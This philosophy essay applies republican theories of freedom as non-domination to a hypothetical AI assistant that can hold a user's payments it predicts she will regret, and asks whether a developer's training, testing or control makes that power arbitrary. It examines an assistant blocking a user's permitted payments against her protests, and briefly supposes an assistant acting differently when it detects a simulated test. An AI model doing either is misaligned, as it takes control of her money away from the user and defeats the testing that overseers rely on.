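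Pettit's most telling example is the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. According to Pettit, Kolodny's ideal would be satisfied if Torvald were entirely good-willed and perhaps even regretted his power, whereas a republican would still want to change the law. This claim needs a small qualification. In Pettit's own summary of Kolodny, submission alone can amount to subordination, so Nora might remain Torvald's inferior if she felt grateful for his restraint. But if she also stopped feeling grateful, the subordination would end even though the law still gave him the same power.

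Pettit draws out the awkward consequence that if defiance can end subordination, people who fail to be defiant are partly to blame for their position. Ana, too, could escape her bookkeeper's superiority by learning to take her rent payments for granted, though she would still need him to send them.

These replies show that someone can object to a power without objecting to a rank. They don't show that power alone explains our reaction to the kindly master, who is also a human superior. Cases of domination by organisations are better evidence about machines. A local council with the power to discriminate against one part of town cannot be anyone's superior in Kolodny's sense, but the residents would still have good reason to complain about that power. If they can be unfree without being inferior to anyone, then so can a user, even though her assistant isn't a person.

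Pettit's theory does require a dominator to be aware of its power, and an assistant might not meet this condition. Pettit was writing about people and organisations, and it is unclear whether software counts as aware because it keeps a record of what it is permitted to do. If an assistant cannot be aware in the required sense, it cannot dominate Ana, and a republican would have to direct the complaint at the company that gave it the power to hold her payments.

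## Is power that reliably serves the user's interests still arbitrary?

Suppose Ana's assistant holds only the payments it predicts she will regret, its predictions are excellent, and its training has left it with no aim except her welfare. A defender of the assistant could then deny premise 2 of the objection, that the assistant can use or withhold its power at will. The defender would say that it always does what is best for Ana, so her payments depend on her interests and not on its will. Whether this answer works depends on what makes power arbitrary, and republicans disagree about that.

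### Arbitrary power and arbitrary interference

In everyday English, a decision is arbitrary if there is no good reason for it, so an assistant with an excellent reason for every hold would not be arbitrary. But in a footnote to his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. The first is a power that nothing checks, however wisely its holder interferes. The second is a power to interfere in some objectionable way, for instance without justification. Pettit says that writers who overlook the difference wrongly take the republican definition of freedom to contain a value judgement. His own wording from 1997 may have encouraged them, since a capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" could mean either.

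A welfare-maximizing assistant's power to interfere would be arbitrary if only its own judgement determined when it used that power. This would be true even of a perfect assistant that nobody could accuse of interfering arbitrarily. A developer therefore can't answer the objection just by showing that the assistant makes good decisions.

Republicans have a reason to keep value judgements out of the definition of "arbitrary". If the word meant "unjust", a perfectly just master would dominate nobody. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on republicanism, the republican account of freedom would then become a general account of the human good.

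### Interests, control and rules

In *Republicanism*, Pettit held that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. He later explained that he meant interests people avow or are ready to avow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination. If Ana has never mentioned that she wants her rent to arrive on time but would say so as soon as anyone asked, she is ready to avow that interest. On this interest-tracking account, the assistant's power isn't arbitrary if something forces it to track Ana's interests as she sees them, even if she doesn't control the assistant herself.

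By 2012, Pettit preferred the term "uncontrolled power", and he required that the people affected by the power control it. The friend who keeps the key to the drinks cupboard passes this test because he follows instructions that the cupboard's owner can change. The encyclopedia's entry on republicanism treats the new word as a clearer name for the old idea. Samuel Arnold and John Harris, in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), instead treat interest-tracking and control as rival views, and find them in different periods of Pettit's work. For assistants, at least, the two tests can give different results, because a regulator might force an assistant to serve its users' interests without giving any user a say in how it did so.

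In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers theories that justify a state's power over its residents by its benefits, by its merits, or by the relation between its will and theirs. He favours theories about the will, and argues that among these only control by the people ensures that the state doesn't dominate them. The case for a welfare-maximizing assistant usually rests on its benefits, which on his view are the wrong basis for justifying power.

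The control account has a well-known difficulty with states, because hardly any citizen meaningfully controls one. If its defenders reply that a fair share of control is enough, they bring in fairness, a moral notion. The difficulty is smaller for an assistant that manages one person's payments. Ana shares control of the state with millions of other voters, but she could have complete control over when her own money moves.

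Frank Lovett defends a procedural account in *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012). He argues that power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The people affected need not have written the rules or agree with them. In one of his examples, a dominant group lets independent judges enforce a written code of its privileges, confident that the code will favour it. On Lovett's account, this reduces the domination of everybody else. He even says that apartheid might have stopped being domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, although it would still have been oppressive.

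That is hard to accept, because the privileged group would still write the rules. The philosopher Christopher McCammon's idea of "deliberatively isolated" power helps to explain why this matters. If a rule allows a man to put his neighbour in the stocks but forbids him to whip her, he no longer decides alone how she is treated. But if only people like him have a say in the rules, the group's power is as isolated as his used to be. Lovett has since taken a milder position, writing in 2022 that any sort of public constraint on someone's ability to frustrate another person's choices might help to reduce domination.

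Lovett's account also allows for discretion. The American Congress lets the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, use discretion in pursuing certain goals. According to the encyclopedia, this doesn't make anyone less free as long as the bank is held accountable to a shared public understanding of those goals and of the means it may use. A developer could try to defend a welfare-maximizing assistant in the same way, by publishing its goal and the limits on its methods, but something would have to hold the assistant to them.

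According to the encyclopedia, Arnold and Harris defend a version of interest-tracking in which power must track what is "good for all of us" as citizens. They regard this as Pettit's earliest and best view. They developed it for governments, and applying it to an assistant changes the test considerably, because Ana could disagree with a hold that still served the public.

Christian List and Laura Valentini drop the requirement that a constraint be arbitrary to reduce freedom. The blog post *Understanding freedom as independence* (2016) gives their definition of freedom to do something as "the robust absence of relevant constraints" on a person's ability to do it. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that the constraints may be arbitrary or not, so a fair law can reduce someone's freedom as much as a bully can. List and Valentini reject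 the arbitrariness requirement because they think it builds morality into the idea of freedom. On their view, it makes no difference to Ana's freedom whether the assistant's power is arbitrary.

Carter and Shnayderman object that without a test of arbitrariness, everybody is unfree all the time. Mark, for example, naps while his wife, who could easily stab him, is in the kitchen. Pettit can say that she has no arbitrary power over him, because in a decent state she couldn't kill him with impunity. List and Valentini can't say this, because they drop the test. They count only constraints in "nearby" possible worlds, meaning situations fairly like the actual one, but this doesn't exclude Mark's case, since a world in which his wife picks up the knife differs from ours only in what she decides. This is a good reason to keep some test of arbitrariness. Without one, Ana would have much the same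 complaint about her assistant as about any passer-by who could snatch her phone.

### Three versions of Ana's assistant

Suppose Ana can choose between three assistants, all of which can hold her payments:

- The trained assistant. Its developer has trained it to hold a payment only when this serves her interests as she sees them. Nothing outside the assistant would stop it from holding others.
- The regulated assistant. It holds payments of more than £1,000 to new recipients for 24 hours, under published rules that Ana had no part in making. Her bank refuses any other hold and releases the money when the time is up.
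- The instructed assistant. It follows rules that Ana writes herself and can change at a day's notice. Her bank enforces these too.

The accounts give different verdicts on the power over her payments:

| Account | Trained assistant | Regulated assistant | Instructed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interest-tracking**, by her own judgement | Arbitrary, unless training counts as force | Arbitrary where the rules depart from her interests | Not arbitrary |
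| **Interest-tracking**, by the good of all citizens | Arbitrary, unless training counts as force | Not arbitrary if the rules serve that good | Uncertain, since her rules might not serve it |
| **Procedural** | Arbitrary, unless training reliably holds it to a publicly known goal | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary |
| **Control** | Arbitrary | Arbitrary, unless she shares control of the rules | Not arbitrary |
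| **Freedom as independence** | Unfree to make any payment it could hold | Unfree to make large payments to new recipients at once | Unfree until a change to her rules takes effect |

The regulated assistant divides republicans most. It has no leeway, so any arbitrary power over Ana belongs to whoever writes the rules. If a trade association wrote them, a follower of Pettit would say the association dominates her. If parliament wrote them, she has a citizen's share of control over them. In his 2026 paper, Pettit compares laws against private domination to antibodies in the blood, which make a person immune just by being there. Ana wouldn't need to know about such a law for it to protect her, but she and her fellow citizens would need to control the legislature.

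Non-arbitrary rules can also be bad. The encyclopedia imagines a community that regulates people's lives in minute detail through known, non-arbitrary rules. Most people wouldn't want to live there, which suggests that they value being left alone as well as freedom from arbitrary power. If parliament required assistants to hold every payment for a week, Ana could reasonably object even if nobody dominated her.

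The instructed assistant does best because Ana writes its rules and can change them. But its developer can't promise that it will maximise her welfare, since she might write rules that do her no good. The benevolent master objection is chiefly about the trained assistant. On most of these accounts, whether that assistant's power is arbitrary depends on whether training counts as a constraint.

### Can training force an assistant to serve its user?

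According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds in his 2012 book that domination continues until external checks "remove or replace the interference option" or put it "cognitively off the menu". A bank that refuses unauthorised holds removes the option. A heavy fine for each improper hold replaces it with a costlier one. An option is off the menu if the powerful party never considers it. Lovett agrees that the powerful cannot reduce domination by regulating themselves.

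This standard follows from the case of the kindly master. His kindness restrains him, perhaps very reliably, but no republican would call his slaves free. That would be true even if strict parents had made him kind, because the kindness, though its cause was external, is now part of his character.

Training an assistant is similar in this respect. The developer's rewards and penalties stop when the training stops, and the assistant keeps a disposition to behave in certain ways. If it later held back a payment for some other reason, there would be no training to correct it.

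Someone might reply that causes other than rules or people can force an agent to act in certain ways. Arnold relies on this idea in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, where he argues that market pressure forces capitalists to maximise profits and so, often, to use their power against their workers' interests. By the interest-tracking test, their power is arbitrary even though the market constrains them tightly, because it pushes them against those interests. If pressure can make power arbitrary, then pressure to serve people's interests could presumably help to make it non-arbitrary. But a capitalist who ignores the market today can lose his business tomorrow, whereas an assistant that departs from its training faces no consequences unless somebody notices and acts, in which case that person is the check on its power.

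Pettit does allow one kind of internal restraint, the kind that disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A landlord might be legally able to evict his tenants at will but so terrified of confrontation that he could never serve a notice. His restraint doesn't depend on his goodwill, since he couldn't evict them even if he came to hate them.

Training could perhaps disable an assistant in this way, but the incapacity would have to be very selective. Holding payments is part of the assistant's job, so it would need to be able to hold the payments Ana will regret but no others, even though it uses the same access to her account for both. The assistant tells them apart by predicting what she will regret. If it wrongly predicts that she will regret paying a deposit on a flat, it will hold the deposit without any change in its aims. So an assistant that could never want to harm her could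 still stop a payment she had every reason to make.

Sparrow argued that a superintelligence would dominate us even if it never wanted to act against us or change its motives, because it could act against us if it wanted to. People would be free only if its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow thought it unclear whether a machine with hardwired limits on its desires would still be an agent, and he doubted that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

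His worry about agency is less serious on Pettit's definition. In the 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent even if it has only ready-made plans for a limited range of circumstances. His examples include beach life-savers, who have one plan for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer caught in a current. An assistant with fixed motives could therefore be an agent, and could dominate its user if it kept the power to interfere.

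Sparrow's other worry, about whether the limits would hold, is less pressing for a consumer assistant that its developer can test and retrain. But he also feared that locking in an AI's motives would lock in its idea of our interests, which might not match our own. This applies directly to Ana, because if she retires or comes to love motorcycles at 60, an assistant with a fixed picture of her welfare could keep protecting interests she no longer has.

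Pettit's later work leaves some room for training to reduce domination. In his 2024 chapter, he lists several ways domination can vary, and says that an agent's ability to interfere may depend on how psychologically congenial it finds intrusion. Someone who can hardly bring himself to read another person's letters has less power over her privacy than someone who snoops readily. If the same holds for machines, training that gave an assistant a strong aversion to holding payments would somewhat reduce Ana's domination but not end it. This fits awkwardly with the claim that only external or disabling restraints count, unless Pettit has in mind aversions that come close to disabling.

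Some critics think that republicans undervalue good character. Melvin Rogers, drawing on nineteenth-century Black American writers, argues that legal checks alone could not end the domination of Black Americans, because white Americans' attitudes also had to change. He still thinks legal checks are necessary. By the same reasoning, developers should both train assistants to have good character and constrain them.

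The philosopher Eva Kittay goes further in defending well-meaning power. She holds that a carer with unequal power over a dependent person dominates that person only by abusing that power. On this view, the trained assistant doesn't dominate Ana. But Kittay's critics point out that the view also implies that a wife who escapes her husband's interference by constantly placating him isn't dominated. A defender of the assistant who says that training alone makes Ana free would have to give up the republican verdict that even a kindly master dominates. Training can count as force only if it makes the assistant unable, rather than merely unwilling, to interfere improperly.

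### What Ana says she wants and what is good for her

Even if training could force an assistant to follow someone's interests, it would matter which interests. Pettit's requirement concerns interests as people themselves judge them, but a welfare-maximizing assistant estimates what is good for its user. That might mean what philosophers call her idealised interests, the ones she would have if she were calm, well informed and thinking clearly. For example, Ana says she wants the motorcycle, but the assistant calculates that she would not want it if she had read the accident statistics and looked at her savings.

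Regret is an awkward case between the two. When the assistant predicts that Ana will regret a purchase, it predicts what she will avow later. If she thanks it the next morning, it has tracked an interest she now avows but didn't avow when she tried to pay. Her gratitude doesn't settle whether the assistant's power was arbitrary, because on Pettit's account a welcome hindrance still reduces freedom unless the person it hinders controls it.

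We have good reasons to look beyond what people say they want. A woman whose family has taught her that she shouldn't have money of her own may sincerely ask an assistant to send her whole salary to her brother each month. If her interests are only what she says they are, an assistant that always complies tracks them perfectly. The encyclopedia raises this problem for accounts based on what people actually value, because such accounts cannot recognise that people who have been thoroughly brainwashed by others are dominated. Cécile Laborde, a republican political theorist, appeals instead to what people have reason to value. By her standard, someone could say that the brother's control of the money is against the woman's interests, even if she has learned to say otherwise.

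But if tracking idealised interests makes power non-arbitrary, a perfect welfare-maximizing assistant cannot dominate anyone. It could hold a hundred of Ana's payments despite her protests, and she would count as free as long as it was right each time. Berlin distrusted positive liberty because it invites the same reasoning. Lovett makes a related objection to accounts like Arnold and Harris's. Once we define non-arbitrary power by what is really good for people, we lose the separate worry about domination and can ask only whether the powerful have understood the good correctly. People also disagree about what is good, so some will experience even the wisest decision as an imposition of somebody else's will.

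The political theorist Ian Shapiro takes a more limited view. He would let parents judge their children's interests unless they deny the children essentials such as schooling or health care. His standard is what a person needs to live as a normal adult in a democracy. An assistant following a similar rule might hold a payment that would leave Ana unable to buy food or medicine, but not the deposit on a motorcycle she could afford. This rule would protect her from many impositions in the name of welfare, but someone would still have to decide what counted as essential and make the assistant keep to it.

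Appealing to idealised interests also changes what Ana's disagreement can show. Her saying "I do want this" is strong evidence of a mistake if the assistant has to follow the interests she avows, but an assistant that follows the interests of a wiser Ana may only take it as confirmation that the actual Ana isn't thinking clearly. The interest-tracking account was supposed to hold power to a standard that the people affected could recognise as theirs, and Ana may never recognise an idealised standard. She might still choose it, as some people ask a friend to stop them from doing anything foolish. On the control account, the assistant's power would then be acceptable because she could withdraw the request, even if the assistant were quite wrong about what a wiser Ana would want.

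## Does power that will almost never be misused still make the user unfree?

A developer could concede that nothing outside Ana's assistant stops it from improperly holding her payments, but point out that it almost certainly never will. Most people would find this reassuring, and some philosophers think it is also a reason to call her free, or very nearly free.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer are leading defenders of this view. Like Berlin, they define freedom as the absence of interference, but they also count interference that hasn't happened. As Carter and Shnayderman explain, the likelier it is that someone would stop a person if she tried to do something, the less free she is. A prisoner who never tries his cell door is still unfree, because the lock would certainly stop him if he did.

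This view can explain much of what republicans find wrong with the kindly master. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to railway lines, where one choice may lead to a main line with many more branches and another to a siding. A slave who depends on flattery may be able to speak his mind or avoid a whipping, but not both. Carter and Kramer count the combinations of actions open to him, and he has far fewer than a free person, however good he becomes at flattery.

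A slave whose master leaves him alone is normally much more likely than other people to suffer interference later. Carter and Shnayderman allow that he could be virtually as free as a non-slave, but only if his master were extremely unlikely to interfere with him, whatever the slave did, and also extremely unlikely to sell him, give him away, or die without arranging for his release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

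In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter concludes that people who hold the two definitions will give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, which he calls the "equivalent-judgements thesis". The two sides still disagree about why slaves are unfree. Goldwater writes in *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020) that Pettit thinks slavery makes people unfree by its nature, while Carter and Kramer think it does so because slaves are in fact more likely to suffer interference. Carter and Kramer likewise treat it as an empirical fact that democracy promotes freedom better than fascism does.

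### Ten options and a gentle giant

Suppose Ana could do any of ten things with her money today, and for each there is a 0.1% chance that her assistant would block it if she tried. The expected number of open options is 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so by this measure the assistant takes away a hundredth of one option. The measure is rough, since it weights all ten equally and leaves out how they combine, but it shows how little a remote risk matters on Carter and Kramer's view.

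The republican verdict doesn't depend on the percentage. If the assistant can block any of the ten options at will, Ana lacks republican freedom in all of them. An outside check could change that verdict even if it left the percentage where it was:

| What restrains the assistant | Chance that it would block each option | Expected number of open options | Republican verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its good disposition | 0.1% | 9.99 | Unfree |
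| Only a much worse disposition | 50% | 5 | Unfree |
| A heavy fine on the developer for every block Ana hasn't authorised | 0.1% | 9.99 | Free, if the fine makes her secure enough |

Carter and Shnayderman think that failing to distinguish a 0.1% risk of interference from a 50% risk counts against a theory of freedom. If the mere possibility of interference takes away all of someone's freedom, actual interference can't reduce it further. A slave whose master beats him every day would then be no less free than a slave whose master leaves him alone. Pettit agrees that this is implausible. He has tried to avoid this conclusion by distinguishing what compromises freedom from what only conditions it, but Carter and Shnayderman argue that the distinction contradicts his claim that domination by itself makes people unfree.

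Kramer imagines a gentle giant who lives at the edge of a village. He is strong enough to make himself its tyrant, but he has no wish to and leaves everyone alone. Kramer thinks the villagers are hardly less free than if the giant lived somewhere else, because he is so unlikely to interfere. Pettit's definition implies that the giant dominates them all if only his gentleness restrains him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the giant alongside persuasive people who could talk the gullible out of their savings. A state that set out to minimise domination might have to hinder strong or persuasive people, which few people would want.

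The giant has a kindly master's power without the institution of slavery. Readers who think the villagers are free and the slaves are not must be relying on something besides unchecked power, perhaps the law that makes the slaves somebody's property. That judgment would support Gädeke's view that domination needs this kind of backing. By her standard, Ana's assistant is a more plausible dominator than the giant, because the assistant's power rests on a contract and on the cooperation of Ana's bank.

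Unlike the giant, the assistant is also meant to interfere sometimes. Carter and Kramer count a hold as interference even if it does Ana good. If the assistant would certainly hold a deposit on a motorcycle, she is unfree to pay it on their view too, even though the assistant wouldn't be misusing its power. Their argument therefore supports calling her free only if the assistant would almost never stop her, rightly or wrongly, whatever she tried.

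Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson also defend a probability view, using the example of a city ordinance that forbids them to paint their house white. The ordinance affects their freedom well before a constable arrives, so they reject the idea that only actual interference reduces freedom. But they think it would be premature to worry about the mere possibility of a constable, and conclude that freedom is the absence of probable impediments.

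Goldwater replies that the ordinance is actual interference, just as the walls of a cell interfere with a prisoner who sits still. He thinks slavery interferes with slaves in the same way, so a defender of non-interference can explain their unfreedom without mentioning probabilities. His argument is harder to apply to Ana, because a wall would stop the prisoner if he tried to leave, whereas her assistant would let nearly all her payments through.

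### The general and the bully

Gerald Gaus, another critic of Pettit, thought that the robustness requirement counts people as unfree because of constraints they barely feel, or don't feel at all. In 2003 he imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus didn't know about the general, who never did anything to him. Gaus accepted that he would have been a little less secure than he thought. But he found it counterintuitive that, on Pettit's definition, he would also have been less free, and would have become freer when the general gave up his missiles.

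Some republicans would deny that the general dominates Gaus. Lovett and McCammon argue that one person can dominate another only within a social relationship, where people take account of what others may do when deciding how to act. Gaus never had to take account of the general. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this reply because people can depend on somebody's will without knowing that he exists. Bryan accepts that the general makes people less free and denies that this is absurd.

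Bryan does so by reinterpreting robustness as a "litmus test" for institutions. Asking what would happen if the general wanted to fire helps us learn whether laws and defences protect people's standing as citizens, rather than directly measuring how many choices each of them has. The general's case points to lax regulation of nuclear weapons and poor enforcement of international law, both of which governments could improve. Bryan also excludes earthquakes, because nobody intends them, as well as constraints that couldn't affect anyone's standing as a citizen and possibilities so remote that human psychology would have to be substantially different.

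Even with these limits, a great deal of power fails the test. Paul Sagar objected that, on the republican view, we are all unfree merely because OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, might sharply raise its prices. Bryan accepts this too, and concludes that the world economy needs far more regulation. Bryan admits that the more protections a constitution fixes in advance, the less citizens can decide through democratic politics, which is a problem for republicans because they want citizens to control the state.

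Bryan's test makes sense for Ana's assistant, because even someone who thinks she was free in practice last year can ask what would protect her if the assistant began to treat her differently. Gaus could reply that a missing safeguard makes her less secure, as he never denied it did in his own case, but that calling this a loss of freedom adds nothing. Bryan's answer depends on the republican idea that a free person has a protected status. Readers who think of freedom as a set of open options will probably side with Gaus.

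Ian Shapiro raises a different difficulty with Pettit's definition. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows he beats up only the black children. The definition seems to imply that he dominates the white children just as much. Shapiro makes the same point with Joe McCarthy, the American senator who hunted for communists in the 1950s. McCarthy had the same power over citizens on the left and the right, but those on the left had far more reason to fear him.

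Carter and Shnayderman's version concerns the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota. Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics in the United States. Carter and Shnayderman say the Act takes more freedom from Musa because the government is much more likely to use its powers under the Act against him. List and Valentini, who treat the mere possibility of a constraint as enough to make someone unfree, would have to say the Act affects both men's freedom equally.

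An assistant could be selective in this way. Suppose it can hold any user's payments but holds only those of people who once had gambling debts. A republican can say that it dominates all its users and also interferes with the former gamblers. According to the encyclopedia, Shapiro's examples do less damage to republicans who accept that domination isn't the only political evil. Still, the former gamblers might insist that they are less free than other users as well as worse treated. Pettit could agree, since he allowed in his 2024 chapter that an agent's power may depend on how congenial it finds intrusion. But he would then be accepting that an agent's inclinations affect how free other people are, which is close to what Carter and Kramer recommend.

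### If domination is everywhere

A driver could run over a pedestrian, and a waiter could poison a customer. If powers like these amount to domination, it is an unavoidable part of living among other people, and nobody can treat it as an injustice. Philosophers call this general worry "cheap domination". In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit respond to Thomas Simpson's related charge that a people able to control its state would dominate each of its members.

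One republican reply is that the right test is whether someone could interfere without risking a penalty from the law or from other people, not whether interference is physically possible. Laws against domestic violence don't make it impossible for a husband to hit his wife, but they mean he risks punishment if he does. In recent work, Lovett describes such sanctions as helping to make a would-be abuser "ignorable". The waiter is ignorable in this sense, because customers can reasonably order their lunch without considering whether he might poison it.

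Pettit also replies that security need only be adequate, and sees no basis for Kolodny's claim that republicans really want "insulation from encroachment". His test is whether people have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. A timid person may be afraid without good reason, and a brave person may have good reason to be afraid and defy it. So Ana's calm about her assistant doesn't show that she is free, and becoming anxious wouldn't make her unfree.

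The critics can answer that penalties protect people only by making interference less likely, so likelihood is what matters. Carter and Shnayderman also question what republicans mean by "impunity". If people act with impunity only when punishment is impossible, then in a country with laws against stabbing, the power to stab someone takes away nobody's freedom, however easy it is to use. If people instead act with impunity whenever they actually escape punishment, no state can make anyone free, because any crime might go unpunished.

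As Bryan explains, Pettit himself appeals to probability when he considers powers that people don't yet have, which concern him only if people are likely enough to acquire them. Kramer doubts that distinguishing these from existing powers makes much practical difference. He argues that anyone who wants to make oppression less likely will usually do best to stop people from accumulating so much power. Kramer and Pettit could therefore both support strict limits on what an assistant may do with a user's bank account.

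Republicans' best defense is that it matters why interference is unlikely. If the assistant or its developer came to want to hold more of Ana's payments, a fine would still protect her, but a good disposition would already be gone. The critics can include the chance of such a change in their calculations, but they need a way to estimate it.

### Evidence about an assistant's future conduct

Software makes this easier in one respect. Nobody can watch a slaveholder in a million situations, but a developer can run copies of an assistant through a million simulated payments and count the improper holds. If the developer finds none in *n* independent trials, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is three in a million for a million trials. Ana's 200 payments can show only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. An assistant with a 0.1% chance of improperly holding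 each payment would get through 200 of them with no improper holds about 82% of the time.

This helps the critics, who need the probability of misuse to be low and good evidence that it is. An assistant also has no temper to lose, and it won't die and leave Ana to an heir, although its developer could sell the business. It might come closer than any slaveholder to the scenario that Carter and Shnayderman thought unrealistic. A republican would still ask what would stop the assistant if its disposition changed, and the trials don't show that. But if a regulator ran them and could order the developer to fix whatever it found, they would be part of an outside check.

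A developer can also change an assistant for all its users overnight. Suppose a million people use it, and each has a 0.1% chance of suffering an improper hold this year. If the holds occur independently, about 1,000 people will suffer one. If the only possible cause is a single bad update that affects everyone, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody suffers one and a 0.1% chance that all million do. Each user's risk and the expected number of victims are the same in both cases. A measure of one person's freedom, like Ana's 9.99 options, therefore can't show that a million people depend on the same decision.

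Pettit would say that the possibility of a bad update makes the user unfree, however unlikely it is, because the developer already has the power to issue one. He would count a hacker's power to take over the assistant only if the hacker were likely enough to get it. Yet the scale of an update can also help the developer's defence. If an update left a million people's rent unpaid, journalists and lawyers would hear about it within hours, and a developer that expects this has a strong reason to be careful. But an update that affected only former gamblers would be much easier to miss.

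Past behaviour is also weak evidence about new situations. The figure of three in a million depends on Ana's future payments resembling the simulated ones. She might move abroad, inherit a house or donate to a political movement that didn't exist when the developer ran its trials. A major update may in effect produce a different assistant from the one the developer tested. An assistant might also behave differently if it could tell a simulated payment from a real one.

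This uncertainty favours the republicans in practice, because Carter and Kramer's view requires a probability for everything Ana might try, including things that neither she nor the developer has thought of. A republican only has to find out who could hold her payments and what would stop them from doing so. Ana may be able to learn this from her contract and her bank. But a verdict isn't correct just because it is easier to reach. Carter and Kramer can say that Ana may be less free than the developer's figures suggest, and that nobody yet knows by how much.

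## Who has the power over users, the assistant or its developer?

Ana's assistant decides whether to hold a payment, but its developer trained it and can retrain it or shut it down. Republicans need to know which of them has power over her, because on their view domination always has a dominator. Lovett, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that "to be dominated is to have a master". A storm that brings down the telephone lines could also stop Ana's rent payment, but that would be bad luck rather than domination. Domination is a complaint against other people or the bodies they form, so republicans look for an agent, something that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires.

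### Does an assistant know what it can do?

Pettit also requires this agent to be aware of its power, because someone who doesn't know about a means of interfering can't use it. Suppose a landlady has a key to her tenant's flat in a box of old keys, but doesn't know what it opens. On Pettit's view, she doesn't yet dominate the tenant in this respect.

Kolodny replies that ignorance shouldn't satisfy republicans, because it is hardly an external constraint, and that such powers will probably be discovered. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant and accepts the second, but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to begin. With software, that could happen in seconds if an assistant checks its permissions before each task and finds the forgotten key. A developer that wants to prevent domination should therefore remove permissions the assistant doesn't need, even ones it has never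 used.

If awareness means conscious experience, nobody knows how to test an assistant for it. But Pettit's reason for the awareness condition concerns only the ability to interfere, so it seems enough that the assistant represents its power and that this representation guides what it does. A bank's fraud filter that blocks every payment above a fixed sum doesn't represent its own powers, but assistants built on language models usually receive a written description of their tools and choose among them. If Ana's assistant uses its hold function when it predicts regret, and looks for another way to stop her when that function is missing, it meets the condition in this weaker sense. Its own statement that it can hold payments would be weaker evidence, since language models sometimes claim abilities they don't have.

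Pettit's definition of an agent has also become broader. He now counts plan-taking agents, such as the beach life-savers, who follow ready-made plans. In earlier work he said that only plan-making agents, which work out what to do in an open range of circumstances, had a will. By that older standard, an assistant that only applied a fixed list of rules could not dominate anyone, but Ana's assistant could, because it has to decide what to do about purchases that nobody listed in advance.

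### Degrees of agency

Agency may also come in degrees. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates systems on five dimensions, so that one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. None of the five presupposes consciousness. Ana's assistant would do fairly well on most of them:

- Goal-directedness. In the minimal sense, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict or explain its behaviour. A chess program qualifies and a pocket calculator doesn't. Ana's assistant qualifies, because the goal of sparing her regret explains which payments it holds.
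- Autonomy. The system starts acting without someone's prompt, and at a higher level it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Ana's assistant acts whenever an invoice or invitation arrives.
- Efficacy. The system changes the world without needing a person to act for it. Ana's assistant can stop a payment by itself.
- Planning. The system does one thing because it will make another possible later. Ana's assistant might move money into her current account on Monday so that her rent can go out on Friday.
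- Intentionality. The system acts for reasons. For Dung, it is enough that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. It is unclear whether Ana's assistant can do this.

Dung rated the ChatGPT of the time low on autonomy because it did nothing until prompted. Dung also held that language models lack even minimal efficacy if they only produce text. These judgments no longer fit assistants that run tasks on a schedule and operate other software, though they still fit an assistant that only gives advice.

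Domination doesn't require a high score on every dimension. Efficacy matters most for a gatekeeper, because an assistant that can't act on the world can't remove an option by itself. An adviser without efficacy can still misrepresent an option to its user, who then acts on the misrepresentation. Intentionality as Dung describes it seems to require more than Pettit's awareness condition does, since an agent could know that it can hold a payment without being able to reflect on its reasons for holding it.

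The autonomy dimension suggests that the developer has power over users. Dung holds that if a system's dispositions are mostly built in, its designer still controls much of its behaviour. A highly autonomous system must be able to develop goals its designer didn't intend. A welfare-maximizing assistant that works properly keeps the goal its developer chose. It may be enough of an agent to dominate Ana, but much of what it does to her is also the developer's doing.

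### The developer as a group agent

Even if an assistant has no will of its own, someone else's will may govern its users. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automation could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no wills and so cannot dominate. But Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination* that they also recognise that a bank's lending algorithm might "simply transmit the will of its creators". A borrower would then be in the bank's power, whether or not the algorithm was an agent.

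Christian List and Pettit's theory of group agents explains how a company can have a will even though its many employees disagree with one another. A collection of people becomes a group agent when they organise themselves to act together on shared beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who all despise their professor. They could drive him off the campus if they all chose to, but they are only a collection of individuals until they agree to do it the next time he sets a surprise quiz. That agreement makes them a group agent with power over him.

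An AI developer passes this test easily. It has officers who can commit it to a plan, and employees who carry out the plan because they expect their colleagues to do the same. In Pettit's terms it is a plan-making agent, and he lists the relation between corporations and consumers as one in which domination can arise. The awareness condition is also easier for a developer to meet than for an assistant. A developer may not know everything its assistant has learned to do, but it knows that it can retrain the assistant, change its rules and withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised it on 18 August 2026, adding, among other things, a section on how assistants should describe their own capabilities and limits.

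Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, makes the case against developers in most detail. She divides the people around an AI system into its "shapers", who develop and deploy it, and the "affected", who include its direct and indirect users and society more widely. A patient whose hospital uses an AI system to help with diagnosis is affected by it even if she never touches it. Maas studies systems in sectors such as health care and public administration, and argues that their developers come to dominate end-users in three ways:

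- Decisions. Developers and deployers make the choices about a system that affect everyone else.
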